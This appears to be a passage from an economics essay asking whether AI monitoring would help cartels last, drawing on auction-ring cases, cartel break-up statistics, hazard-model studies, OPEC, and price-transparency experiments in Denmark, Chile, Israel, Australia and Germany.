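Imakatsu bid 630 million yen and the others bid between 705 million and 723 million. The gap between the two lowest bids was about 11 per cent of the town's maximum price. In the ring's other auctions, that gap averaged under 1 per cent and never reached 4 per cent. Imakatsu could have bid tens of millions of yen more and still won. According to the court, the ring chose such high losing bids to make Imakatsu's bid hard to guess.

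The logic is simple enough to write down. Measure bids as profit above cost, and let *V* be what a designated loser expects from staying in the ring. If the loser knows the winning bid, it can slip just under it and take the contract, so the winner can't safely bid more than *V*. If the winner draws its bid at random and keeps it secret, a loser who cheats with a bid of *b* wins only when the secret bid is higher. Cheating doesn't pay if

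*b* × (chance that the secret bid is above *b*) ≤ *V*.

With *V* at 100, the winner can sometimes bid 150, as long as it bids higher than that at most two-thirds of the time. When members are patient and the town's maximum price is high enough, winning bids under the best scheme average about 169 and never exceed 200. In the published version, Kawai and colleagues fit the model to the ring's bids and estimate that random secret bidding may raise profits by about 56 per cent.

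That estimate comes from a model, and the court records describe one unusual auction. The records show that Kitagawa and Nishio settled on 630 million yen at a meeting the day before, but that isn't evidence that they chose the figure at random. There is much stronger evidence for the attempt to hide the bid than for the profit it earned.

This secrecy did not weaken monitoring, because everyone could see who had cheated once the town opened the bids. It only kept members from knowing the winning bid in advance, which they would have needed to cheat profitably.

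### Whether totals are enough

*Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) shows that sharing only the industry's total sales can help a cartel collude. Competition authorities have often treated totals as fairly harmless because they don't reveal which member has cut prices.

One model uses Stigler's setting of secret price cuts, with firms that sell somewhat different products. In some circumstances where each firm's sales are very erratic, no arrangement lets the firms earn much more than they would by competing. But the industry's total sales usually vary much less. A secret price cut is likely to raise the total, so an unexpectedly high total is good evidence that some firm has cheated. If a third party publishes accurate totals, the firms can earn close to monopoly profits without identifying the cheater.

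The result differs from Sannikov and Skrzypacz's because the total is a much less noisy signal than a price the firms watch continuously. A coalition that rarely gets false alarms can punish everybody without losing much to mistaken punishments. Collective punishment still works badly in large groups, and a price cut that only moves customers from one member to another would not change the total.

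The figures also have to be true. Awaya and Krishna assume that somebody has audited them, and mention that AC Treuhand did so for the lysine cartel. That claim is hard to reconcile with Harrington and Skrzypacz's description of unverifiable reports, or with the producers' failure to agree on an outside auditor in 1994, so the lysine cartel is poor evidence that audited totals are enough.

### What an AI monitor would have to supply

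An AI system that showed every member everything about the market as fast as possible might do a cartel more harm than good. A more useful monitor would identify the member who had broken the agreement and rarely accuse an innocent one. It would report to whoever enforces the agreement and keep each member's figures secret from the others. It might not need to identify the culprit if its figures were accurate and the group was small.

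A trusted AI intermediary could in principle work this way, and for cartels this is a strong reply to the results above. Human intermediaries already worked much like this. The World Bureau of Metal Statistics returned only totals, and Nishio gave each bidder only the number it needed. Forethought's AI auditor would disclose only its conclusions. It could also report at fixed intervals, which would avoid the problem of hasty reactions. None of the theorems in this section rules out such a monitor.

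But an intermediary can withhold only its own information. If members can use their own AI to estimate a rival's prices and demand from public data, each will be better able to choose when to cheat, whatever the intermediary withholds. These models don't show whether cheap AI would help the monitor more than the cheat, which is an empirical question.

Small groups also have trouble keeping figures private. Japan's competition authority refused to let the country's two producers of titanium sponge share even their combined sales, because each could subtract its own and learn the other's. Compensation payments would also reveal a lot, since a firm told to buy 2,000 tonnes from a rival learns roughly how far the rival fell short. An intermediary could hide this by collecting and paying out the money itself, but the members would then have to trust it with their money as well as their data.

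They would also have to act on accusations without seeing the evidence. In Kumatori the man who gave the instructions was working for that auction's winner, and the others accepted this, but Sewon wouldn't accept its rivals' own accountants. A dictator's ministers would have even more reason for suspicion, because the dictator would probably receive the monitor's reports. Keeping the ministers ignorant of each other's positions might make it harder for them to time a coup, but it would also make it harder for them to resist when the dictator broke his promises to them.

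Using an intermediary can also incriminate a cartel's members. In its decision on the copper tubes cartel, the European Commission treated Halcor's continued reporting of sales figures to the statistical bureau as proof that the producer had not fully withdrawn.

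## What the records of past cartels show

Economists have gathered records of several hundred cartels since the nineteenth century. Most of these cartels ended for reasons other than cheating, but many had also worked hard to monitor their members, which may be why so few collapsed because of cheating. The records therefore only partly support the popular account that cartels used to collapse because members could cheat unnoticed, and that AI that exposed cheating would remove the main cause of collapse.

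### How cartels ended

Levenstein and Suslow compiled the causes of cartel break-up that earlier researchers had recorded. Paul Eckbo had studied two samples of international cartels from 1819 to 1964, James Griffin one from 1888 to 1984, and Suslow one from 1920 to 1939. The survey also includes detailed case studies of 19 industries, with 50 cartel episodes in total. An episode runs from a cartel's formation to its break-up, so an industry whose cartel collapsed and re-formed counts more than once.

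| Sample | Episodes | Cheating or disagreement | Entry or substitute products | War and other outside shocks | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 43.5% | 26.1% | 30.4% | – |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 58.6% | 41.4% | – | – |
| Griffin | 54 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | included under shocks |
| Suslow | 71 | 23.9% | 15.5% | 42.3% | 18.3% |
| Case studies | 50 | cheating under 10%, bargaining about 25% | just over a third | 15% | just over 10% |

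Eckbo's figures and the case studies measure different things, so the figures seem to support the popular account while the case studies seem to refute it. Eckbo counted every internal conflict or defection. Griffin's equivalent category covers both secret cheating and open quarrels over market shares. Griffin also gave some cartels more than one cause for their collapse, so his figures add up to more than 100 per cent. He grouped cartel reorganisations with wars and government action, although some of the reorganisations may have been bargaining failures.

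Only the case studies separate cheating from failed bargaining. Cheating ended three of the 50 episodes, and failure to agree on terms ended about a quarter. Together that is a little under a third, close to Griffin's figure and somewhat above Suslow's, so the sources may be fairly consistent about how often members fell out. In the case studies, members mostly fell out over terms they could all see.

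Even careful researchers have trouble telling whether a cartel collapsed because of secret cheating or an open refusal to cooperate. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted from January to November 1990. In their survey, Levenstein and Suslow wrote that it collapsed because a major producer refused to cooperate in raising prices. In a later study they attributed the collapse to cheating, because one producer had charged much less than the target price. Better monitoring might have deterred a secret price cut, but it would not have prevented an open refusal.

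Price wars cause a similar problem. If Green and Porter are right about them, a researcher who treats each war as a collapse will overstate how often cartels collapse. But Levenstein found that some price wars in the bromine industry were disputes over the terms of the cartel agreement, and another researcher found the same for tea in the early 1930s. Levenstein and Suslow conclude from the whole literature that an actual price war, as opposed to the threat of one, rarely means that a cartel is succeeding.

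The popular account fits American railroads in the late nineteenth century best. The northern lines repeatedly formed pools to limit competition, and these generally lasted two to five years before new competitors or secret cheating broke them up. The economist Paul MacAvoy argued that the pools failed because nobody could stop members from cheating. Modern economists have studied these pools more than any other cartels, but they were the least stable in the survey's case studies, which makes them an unusually good example of the problem that Stigler described.

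### How cartels kept watch

Cheating may have threatened cartels even though it ended few of them. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that a successful cartel has to invest so much in its organisation that cheating becomes a secondary problem.

Members of the Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners in the late 1920s and 1930s, met every week to adjust their agreement and settle questions it had left open. When refiners found new ways to cheat, the members wrote new rules. According to the economists David Genesove and Wallace Mullin, whose 2001 study the survey quotes, the Institute also "served as a court in which an accused firm might prove its innocence". A firm could defend itself with facts or by showing that the accusation made no sense. When refiners broke the rules, the others usually ignored it or matched the offending terms. Outside the South, they did not return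 to open competition, whereas the firms in Green and Porter's model would have.

Such hearings are useful because accusations are often false. Customers of the rayon cartel spread rumours of price cuts to provoke real ones. Makers of DRAM, a type of computer memory, had the same problem decades later. According to customers who sued them, some makers set up a shared mailing list so they could get information from each other instead of relying on buyers.

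Other cartels paid outsiders to handle the figures. Most members of the European cartonboard cartel sent reports on their orders, production, sales and capacity use, some of them weekly, to Fides, a company in Zurich. Fides combined the reports and sent back totals, as it did for several other international cartels. Makers of insulated heating pipes went further and had their auditors certify each firm's annual sales, then exchanged the certificates.

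The vitamin cartels relied on quotas. In vitamin A, a producer that was selling more than its share had to slow its sales so that the others could catch up. A compensation scheme like the lysine producers' corrected any large excess at the end of the year. Monitoring was even easier for vitamin B2. Takeda was the only member that made the vitamin in Japan, so the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche could follow Takeda's exports in the Japanese government's trade statistics.

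The most thorough arrangement was a joint sales agency, a single office that sold every member's output. Members no longer set their own prices, so they couldn't offer secret discounts. Seven of the 19 industries in the case studies used such an agency, and most of these seven were among the more successful. None of the modern cartels that Levenstein and Suslow later examined used one, presumably because antitrust authorities would soon have noticed. Modern cartels therefore monitor their members less completely than the technology of 1900 allowed.

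### What distinguished the cartels that lasted

*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. Half lasted seven years or more, and the average was 8.1 years. About 80 per cent exchanged information to monitor members, a third had a compensation scheme, and 19 per cent retaliated against a member. All 81 held face-to-face meetings.

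Only six of the 81 cartels ended mainly because of cheating. Another seven ended because producers outside the cartel grew, authorities ended 49 without a member coming forward, 17 ended when a member applied for amnesty, and the cause is unknown for the other two. Authorities ended most of these cartels before cheating could. Among the 13 that collapsed with no authority involved, cheating ended nearly half.

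An amnesty application can also make it hard to see that a cartel had already failed. In February 2005 the members of a wax cartel met in Hamburg and couldn't agree on prices. Shell reported the cartel to the European Commission the following month.

To find out which features went with a longer life, Levenstein and Suslow estimated each cartel's *hazard*, the chance that a cartel that has survived so far will break up this year. Their model assumes that each feature multiplies the hazard by a fixed amount, whatever the cartel's age:

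hazard in year *t* = *h*(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

*h*(*t*) is a baseline risk that can rise or fall as a cartel ages. Each *x* records a feature of the cartel, and might be 1 if it had a compensation scheme and 0 if it didn't. The multiplier exp(*b*) is the *hazard ratio*. A ratio of 2 means the feature goes with twice the annual risk, and 0.5 means half.

They ran the model separately for death by antitrust and for what they call natural death, which includes cheating, entry and a member's decision to seek amnesty. In each run, a cartel that ended from the other cause left the sample on the date it ended.

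| Feature of the cartel | Hazard ratio, natural death | Hazard ratio, death by antitrust |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation scheme | 0.14 | not included |
| Active trade association | 0.22 | 2.52 |
| Retaliated against a member | 4.11 | 0.39 |
| Divided up markets or customers | 0.59 (could be chance) | 0.23 |
| A member unable to cover its interest payments | 3.41 | not included |

Cartels with a compensation scheme thus had about a seventh of the annual risk of natural death. The scheme may have lowered the risk, since it removes much of the reason to oversell. But members who can agree on a scheme probably trust each other more to begin with, as Levenstein and Suslow point out. The two also recorded a feature if the cartel had it at any point in its life. This alone would make compensation schemes look protective, because a cartel that lasted 15 years had more time to set up a scheme than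 one that fell apart after a year.

The same distortion should make retaliation look protective, because long-lived cartels also have more occasions to punish someone. Yet cartels that punished had four times the risk of natural death, so timing can't easily explain that result. But a quarrel over how much each member should get can lead to both punishment and collapse, so the result doesn't show that punishment destroys cartels. In the heating-pipe cartel, the producer Løgstør rejected terms proposed by the industry leader, ABB, which responded with a price war that cut prices in major markets by 20 per cent. The producers had certified sales figures, but they disagreed about how much each should get.

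Trade associations made cartels much less likely to break up on their own but more likely to be broken up by antitrust authorities. They gave members somewhere to communicate and settle disputes, but they also made cartels more visible and left written records.

The effect of financial distress closely fits the theory of repeated games, since a firm that may be bankrupt next year has a low discount factor. The weakest member's finances mattered, while general interest rates made no measurable difference.

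### Why the missing effect of monitoring means little

Monitoring itself had no significant effect on natural death. This is weak evidence against the worry about AI, because the data could hardly have shown an effect. Only about 17 of the 81 cartels did not monitor, and only 32 of the 81 count as natural deaths, so the comparison depends on a handful of natural deaths. The cartels that did not monitor may also have had less need to, because their markets were already easy to observe.

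The opposite problem is that the most fragile cartels may monitor the most, which would make monitoring look less effective than it is. *Cartel Duration and Endogenous Private Monitoring and Communication* (Zhou 2012), a preliminary paper, tries to correct for this using 135 cartels that the European Commission had uncovered. About 41 per cent of them combined information exchange with compensation. In a simple comparison, these cartels lasted no longer than the rest.

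Zhou then turned to the number of national languages among a cartel's members, which should affect whether the cartel combined monitoring with compensation but not otherwise affect how long it lasted. Senior executives who negotiate a cartel's terms can usually manage in a foreign language, but the junior managers who exchange monthly figures may not. Cartels with more languages used the combination less. When Zhou used only the variation that language could explain, monitoring with compensation appeared to cut the risk of break-up more than sevenfold.

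This result depends on the assumption that language affects how long a cartel lasts only through monitoring. Zhou tries to rule out other routes, such as cultural closeness, but a common language would surely also help members bargain and trust each other. The raw figures also don't show a clear pattern, since cartels with two languages lasted 129 months on average, compared with 96 months for those with one. Nor can the estimate separate monitoring from compensation. It is better evidence that simple comparisons understate the value of monitoring than that the true effect is sevenfold.

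In the United States, the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write legal "codes of fair competition", many of which restricted competition. According to Zhou, the economist Jason Taylor found that codes with explicit monitoring, quotas and limits on new capacity held down output more effectively. These cartels didn't have to hide, and Taylor measured their effect on production, which matters more to outsiders than how long they lasted.

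### When everyone can see the cheating

Members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) have often openly exceeded their quotas. Levenstein and Suslow exclude OPEC from both studies because governments have goals beyond profit and different ways of enforcing agreements. OPEC is therefore an imperfect guide to private cartels, but it does show that detection can fail to prevent cheating when punishment is weak.

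OPEC uses outside sources to estimate how much oil each country pumps. In 2024 and 2025, these estimates repeatedly showed that Iraq and Kazakhstan, which belongs to the wider OPEC+ group that includes Russia, were exceeding their quotas. The group mainly responded by having both countries promise to make up for it by producing less later. Saudi Arabia can respond more harshly by flooding the market, as it did in 1986, but this is a poor way to punish one country for cheating because it hurts every member, including Saudi Arabia.

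The estimates are also less exact than they look. MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) pumped 3.9 million barrels a day in September 2026 by OPEC's figures, while the International Energy Agency expected 4.4 million. The difference is about as large as the UAE's excess over its former quota, by OPEC's figures.

By then the quota no longer applied, because the UAE had left OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May 2026, after 59 years as an OPEC member. Atkinson (2026), in *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit*, writes that years of growing tension had signalled the departure. A better monitor would have had nothing to reveal, since the UAE announced its exit. The US Energy Information Administration estimated that the departure could reduce OPEC's share of world crude output from 35 to 31 per cent, according to Times of Oman's *Opec's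 global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026).

OPEC+ survived with 21 members, and its production in late 2026 was well within its limits, but this is almost no evidence of the members' discipline, because the war between the United States and Iran had disrupted exports for months. MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026) reports that most of the Gulf members were still pumping well below their targets in November. An analyst quoted in Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026) expected the group to enter 2027 more than two million barrels a day under its quotas. At their meeting in late November, the members put off agreeing on the capacity figures they use to calculate those quotas, possibly until June 2027. Dividing the market was the hardest item on their agenda, as it had been for the lysine producers.

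### Competitors from outside

A cartel that solves all its internal problems still has to deal with firms that never joined. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent two years later. By the first half of 1994 the cartel's members had recognised that their agreement was no longer viable and decided to end it. Chinese exports were also the main reason the cartels in vitamins B1 and B2 ended, although cheating was also a problem in the B2 cartel.

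Levenstein and Suslow note that new firms become more likely to enter a cartel's market as time passes, but that bargaining sometimes gets easier as members gain experience. American salt producers tried many ways of fixing prices in the nineteenth century, some with help from state governments. Each attempt collapsed within a year or two because it was too easy for others to start making salt.

More than a third of the 81 modern cartels acted against firms outside the cartel, for example by buying them up or refusing to license technology to them. Members of a cartel in electrical carbon products cut off graphite supplies to an East German competitor and set out to undercut it with every customer. How well such tactics work is unclear. Levenstein and Suslow write in their later study that cartels using them were somewhat less likely to break up, but the hazard ratios they report are around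 2, which would mean a higher risk. The ratios are probably high because cartels use these tactics when a rival already threatens them.

Attacking outsiders can also backfire. The heating-pipe cartel, whose members audited one another's sales, tried to drive a competitor called Powerpipe out of business. Powerpipe complained to the European Commission, and the complaint brought down the cartel.

### The cartels that left no record

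All of these figures come from cartels that somebody caught or wrote about. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* (Connor, 2011) collects more than 20 estimates and opinions on the share of secret cartels that authorities discover, most of them between 10 and 33 per cent. The records probably leave out very short cartels, which ended before anyone noticed them, and may also leave out the best-run ones, which may never be discovered. Missing the short cartels makes the average lifespan look longer than it is, while missing the best-run ones makes it look shorter.

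Estimates of how long cartels last depend on the sample. The 645 international cartels on Connor's list lasted an average of 82 months, with a median of 57. The 81 cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's study, which required much fuller documentation, averaged 97 months. The cartels in their historical case studies averaged 14 years, partly because scholars like to write about long-lived cartels.

For the question about AI, the most important omission from the records is the cartels that never formed. Suppose that 100 industries could profit from a cartel, but in 60 of them the firms don't try because they couldn't check on each other. Cartels form in the other 40 and all eventually end, three of them because of cheating. Cheating would then account for less than 8 per cent of the recorded endings, even though poor monitoring had prevented 60 cartels from forming.

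Swedish brewers spent about a decade in mostly fruitless negotiations before forming a cartel in 1894. One reason they failed earlier, according to the historian Torbjörn Lundqvist, is that their association had no way to control its members, and supervising them would have cost too much. We know about these failed attempts only because the brewers eventually succeeded. The cartel of 1894 had better controls and lasted eight years. The next one, formed in 1906 with a stronger association behind it, lasted fifty.

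Nobody knows how many industries are in the position of those brewers before 1894. When Britain began requiring firms to register their cartels in 1956, many industries had none to register. The economist George Symeonidis classified 71 industries in his sample as collusive and 80 as competitive. Poor monitoring may explain some of the 80. But he also found that collusion was less common where growth was very fast or very slow, and where firms spent heavily on research and advertising, and cheap monitoring would not change those conditions.

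### Which endings AI could prevent

If the causes that end cartels act independently and at steady rates, removing those responsible for a share *s* of endings multiplies the average life of cartels that do form by 1/(1 − *s*). On this rough calculation, using the case studies' figures, eliminating cheating would add about five months to the life of a cartel that would otherwise last six years on average. Eliminating bargaining failures as well would extend its life to nearly nine years. With the figure for cheating and disagreement in Eckbo's second sample, it would last more than 14 years. How much AI would prolong cartels therefore depends much more on whether it can settle disagreements than on whether it can catch cheating. These figures may be too high, because a cartel that kept its price up for longer would attract more new competitors.

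AI could probably help most with disputes caused by mistrust. An AI auditor with access to every member's sales could have disproved the rumours in the rayon industry within a day, and could have done much of the Sugar Institute's work as a court. AI could also help members revise their agreement when conditions change. Producers of speciality graphite wrote rules in advance for movements in exchange rates. Software could help a cartel write such rules for many more events, and estimate how each firm's quota should change when demand falls.

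AI monitoring would help less when members agree on the facts but want a better deal. Løgstør knew what ABB was offering and turned it down. Better information about each side's strength might end such a dispute sooner by making it clear who would win a price war, but it might equally show a dissatisfied member that it would do better outside the cartel.

Monitoring can do little about entry, war or insolvency. The vitamin producers could see the Chinese exports without better monitoring. The Second World War ended 12 of the 54 cartels in Griffin's sample, and an auditor could not have prevented that. An auditor might notice early that a member was running out of money, but this could make matters worse. The other firms would know they could no longer count on that member to wait for future profits, and the stronger ones might start a price war to drive it out.

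## What happened when rivals' prices became easier to see

Cartels choose how closely to watch their members, so it's hard to tell from their records what monitoring achieves. Occasionally a new law or court case changes what competing sellers can see of each other. Economists call this a *natural experiment*, because they can compare prices before and after the change, or between places it did and didn't affect. Nobody has proved that the sellers in these studies had a secret agreement, but the results still show whether seeing rivals more clearly helps sellers keep prices up.

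### Concrete in Denmark

Danish makers of ready-mixed concrete used to publish list prices and then give customers confidential discounts averaging more than a quarter of the list price. These were the kind of secret price cuts Stigler had in mind. The Danish competition authority worried that buyers couldn't compare actual prices, so in October 1993 it decided to collect prices from the invoices of 18 plants in three regions and publish them, plant by plant, about once a quarter.

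*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) examined prices after the authority published its first figures in April 1994. Within a year the average price of the two grades of concrete they covered had risen by 15 to 20 per cent, while general inflation was 1 or 2 per cent. The change was sharpest around Aarhus, where the four plants that served nearly the whole market raised their prices by 20 to 25 per cent between April and July. Early in 1994 the plants' prices had differed from their average by up to 30 per cent. By late 1995 they were within about 4 per cent of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

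Neither a shortage of capacity nor rising costs explains the jump in prices well. Construction was recovering at the time, which might have pushed prices up anyway, but Danish concrete production in 1994 was still below its 1991 level. In 1987, the industry had produced more than 50 per cent more than in 1994 while using only about 41 per cent of its production capacity and 62 per cent of its delivery capacity. Wages and energy prices barely moved in 1994, and cement became cheaper.

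The study's main weakness is that it has no proper comparison group. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from regions where the authority published nothing, and the authority refused to release its figures from before 1994. Comparing the three regions helps a little. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the published figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much. Publication should matter most where it reveals the prices of nearly all of a seller's real competitors, as it did in Aarhus. But Aarhus is only one city, and something else may have raised prices there that summer.

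The authority stopped publishing in December 1996. By then it had acknowledged that list prices and actual prices had moved closer together only because actual prices had gone up.

The producers' trade association could not easily have done the same job. Albaek and colleagues point out that it would have needed a costly system of checks to stop members misreporting their prices. The government provided those checks for free and gave sellers figures they could trust, taken from real invoices. An AI auditor would offer a cartel roughly the same thing.

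### Petrol in Chile

Chile provides a better-designed test. In February 2012 the government ordered petrol stations to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change at the pump. Stations around Santiago joined in March, and the other regions followed in stages until July.

Because of this staggered start, Luco (2018), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure*, could compare the change in margins at stations already on the website with the change over the same months at stations still waiting to join. A rise in oil prices or a national recession would affect both groups, so the difference between the two changes is a reasonable estimate of the website's effect. As far as Luco could tell, the government had chosen the order in which stations joined for technical reasons.

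The website raised margins, meaning the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price plus tax, by about 9 per cent. The estimate stayed between 8 and 11 per cent with any one of the six cities left out of the data. It was also about 9 per cent using only the months up to August 2012, a useful check because there were no stations left to compare with once every region had joined. All the big brands raised their margins by similar amounts, which would be surprising if one company had just happened to change its pricing policy at the same time.

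The change in margins varied widely between neighbourhoods. Margins rose by about 12 per cent in the poorest areas and fell by about 4 per cent in the richest. Luco had records from a smartphone app that drivers used to look up petrol prices, including where they searched. Margins were highest where people searched a moderate amount and fell where they searched a lot. Once he took searching into account, local income no longer had a clear effect.

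The evidence on searching is weaker than that on the average rise. Nobody randomly assigned drivers to search, and people may search more because of how local stations set prices. The app's records also don't show whether a search came from a driver looking for cheap petrol or a station manager checking on the competition.

The effect of a price website on competition should depend on how many drivers use it to find lower prices. Suppose a station that cuts its price attracts 100 extra customers a week, and its rivals take four weeks to notice and match the cut. The station gains 400 extra customers. If a website lets rivals match the cut after one week, the station gains only 100 and may decide not to bother. But drivers can also see the cut on the website. If 400 of them now switch in that week, cutting the price is as attractive as it was before. The website softens competition if fewer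 than 400 switch and strengthens it if more do.

Luco estimated that a driver who always chose the cheapest nearby station, instead of picking one at random, would save between 8 and 38 US dollars a year, depending on how far the driver was willing to go. The average station gained about 27,000 dollars in 2013 from its higher margin, so stations had a stronger reason than drivers to keep checking the website.

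### Supermarkets in Israel

A similar law in Israel lowered prices. Protests over the cost of living in 2011 led to a law that, from May 2015, required supermarket chains to post online the price of every item in every store. Ater and Rigbi (2019), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, found that prices then fell by 4 to 5 per cent relative to those of similar goods that the law had not affected.

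The law took effect more than a year after it passed, and the researchers used that time to hire a survey firm to record prices in the shops. They then compared these goods with four other groups. The first was the same products in the chains' own online shops, where anyone could already see the prices. The second was products whose prices Israel's consumer council already collected from the same stores. The third and fourth were similar products in pharmacies and small grocery shops, which the law exempted. Each comparison has faults. For example, the online shops might also have responded to the law, and small grocers have different costs. But the faults differ, and all four comparisons gave similar results.

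Shoppers rarely visited the price-comparison websites, but newspapers and broadcasters could use the free data to compare hundreds of items across many stores easily. Discount chains that did well in these comparisons quoted the results in their advertisements. Prices fell most at chains that had been expensive and at stores with little local competition. The chains also began charging the same price in all their stores. Ater and Rigbi think this was probably because customers could now see that one branch charged more than another and might think it unfair.

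So the number of people who look at the data is a poor guide to whether buyers benefit. Israel had somebody with a reason to bring the information to buyers, and most of Chile apparently didn't. A discount chain wants everyone to know that it is cheaper, while two petrol stations with the same costs and nearly the same price have little to advertise.

It may also be harder for supermarkets to collude. Petrol stations have to coordinate prices for only a few grades of fuel, while supermarkets sell thousands of products and can undercut each other on any of them. Ater and Rigbi didn't test whether this mattered, and with only one supermarket study to compare with the studies of concrete and petrol, it is hard to separate the effect of the product from the effect of the publicity.

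Denmark fits the same account moderately well. The buyers were mainly building contractors, who had good reason to care about the price of concrete, and the authority expected them to use its figures to bargain. But the figures showed what other buyers had paid three months earlier, which was of limited use in finding the cheapest supplier, though still good enough for a producer to check whether a neighbour had been giving secret discounts.

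### When one firm lost its view

Prices in Melbourne rose after one seller lost access to information about its rivals' prices. Australia's competition regulator had expected them to fall, as they should if seeing each other's prices helps sellers.

Informed Sources, a data company, ran a platform on which Australia's five largest petrol retailers shared the price at each of their stations every 15 or 30 minutes. Motorists had no access to it. In 2014 the regulator took the company and the retailers to court, alleging that a retailer could use the platform to propose a price rise, watch how the others responded and, if they didn't follow, quickly withdraw the rise or punish them. The parties settled in December 2015. Informed Sources agreed to sell its data to outsiders such as app developers, and one retailer, Coles, agreed to leave the platform the following April.

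The other four retailers lost little, because Informed Sources sent people to drive past Coles stations and note down the prices, usually once a day. It covered 75 stations at first and 98 by June. Coles could presumably have sent out its own staff, but it no longer had a quick and complete view of the market. Monitoring among the five retailers, which had been mutual, became largely one-sided. No new app used the data to help motorists.

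*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) found that margins then rose by an average of 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its four large rivals. The table gives its figures for margins weighted by sales, which are lower because motorists buy more on cheap days and at cheap stations. They compare the ten months from May 2015 with the ten months from May 2016.

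| Retailer | Margin before (cents a litre) | Margin after | Change in daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coles | 7.8 | 11.8 | +4% |
| BP | 8.1 | 10.1 | +51% |
| Caltex | 7.1 | 8.1 | +54% |
| Woolworths | 7.1 | 8.0 | +38% |
| 7-Eleven | 7.0 | 7.8 | +49% |
| Smaller sellers | 3.0 | 4.6 | +77% |

The proposed explanation is that Coles became more predictable once it couldn't follow its rivals' prices closely. Petrol prices in Melbourne move in cycles. Stations raise their prices sharply at about the same time, undercut one another day by day until they make almost nothing, and then raise them again. After losing that information, Coles changed its prices less often. Its rivals could stay slightly below it without fearing that it would immediately undercut them in return, so they had less reason to keep cutting.

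Byrne and colleagues illustrate this with two stations at opposite ends of a road. Drivers prefer the nearer station but will travel for a lower price. Suppose that driving the whole length of the road costs a driver the equivalent of 8 cents a litre. If the stations set their prices at the same moment, each charges 8 cents above cost. If one sets its price first and the other can see it before choosing, the first charges 12 cents above cost and the second charges 10. The first station sets a high price because it knows the other will respond by raising its own. Its profit is 12.5 per cent higher than when both set prices at the same moment, and the second station's is 56 per cent higher.

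Each station in this example does the best it can given what it can see, without colluding. Byrne and colleagues show that models of collusion can produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the rise in margins whether the retailers had an understanding. The rise does show that removing a member's information can make a group of sellers more profitable as a whole. In the model, each retailer would have preferred one of the others to leave the platform, which may explain why none had left voluntarily.

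The study had no unaffected city to compare with, because Coles left the platform across the whole country, and prices in Sydney changed in much the same way. It relies instead on daily data and on the absence of other big changes in the market at the time. Coles's prices had begun to diverge from its rivals' in March 2016, a month before its contract ended, perhaps because it lost access to the data early. The profit figures come from a model of where motorists buy petrol, fitted to surveys of fewer than 200 Melbourne households at a time. Two of the economists had worked on the case for the regulator, and a third for 7-Eleven.

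### Software that answers at once

German petrol stations use pricing software that is closer to the kind of AI people worry about. Since August 2013, the stations have had to report every price change immediately to a public database, which passes the prices to apps and car navigation systems. Pricing software that learns from experience became widely available in 2017, and many German stations adopted a product from a2i Systems, according to Harrington (2024). Such programs take in costs, sales and competitors' prices, set a price, measure the resulting sales, and adjust. The developers report that most customers let the programs run without human intervention.

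No public list shows which stations use the software, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. For each station, they found the week of the sharpest change in each of three measures: how many times a day it changed its price, how large the changes were, and how fast it responded to a competitor. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in the middle of 2017.

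Stations that buy new software may also have better managers or busier locations. To allow for this, the study predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can subsidise the software and train staff on it, and its decision to do so should depend little on any one station's circumstances.

On this basis, adopting the software raised margins by about 9 per cent on average, but margins didn't clearly change at stations with no competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins rose by about 38 per cent when both adopted the software and didn't change when only one did.

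The figures have changed as the work has developed. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a later version that looks at four kinds of behaviour and identifies about 20 per cent of stations as adopters. It puts the average rise in margins at 15 per cent, and the rise in markets with two or three stations, all of which adopted, at almost 40 per cent. An MSI (2024) notice for a talk by Ershov gives 30 per cent for the same comparison. The exact size of the rise is less certain than the finding that margins rise only when every local competitor adopts, which appears in all the versions, including the published article (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024).

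Both stations need the software because a station's gain from undercutting depends on how quickly its competitor responds. If, for example, a price cut earns a station an extra 20 euros an hour until its competitor matches it, the cut is worth 60 euros against a manager who checks prices a few times a day and might take three hours to respond. Against software that responds in three minutes, it is worth one euro. If only one station has the software, its competitor gains almost nothing by undercutting it, but the station with the software can still earn 60 euros by undercutting the manager, so prices continue to fall. Once both respond within minutes, neither has a reason to undercut the other.

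The stations' behavior fits this explanation. After both had adopted, each became more likely to match a price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The station with the higher price also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues identified adopters partly by how quickly they responded to competitors, so the speed of these responses is little evidence by itself. The difference between their responses to cuts and to rises is more informative, because the method didn't select for it.

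The stations had already been able to look up their rivals' prices for almost four years, so the software gave them no new information. It reduced the effort needed to keep checking those prices and the time needed to respond. The German result is therefore better evidence about fast and reliable retaliation than about detection. The two are hard to separate in a cartel, because members can't match a price cut they haven't detected. But a coalition that already knows who is breaking the rules, and is slow or reluctant to respond, might still benefit from automation.

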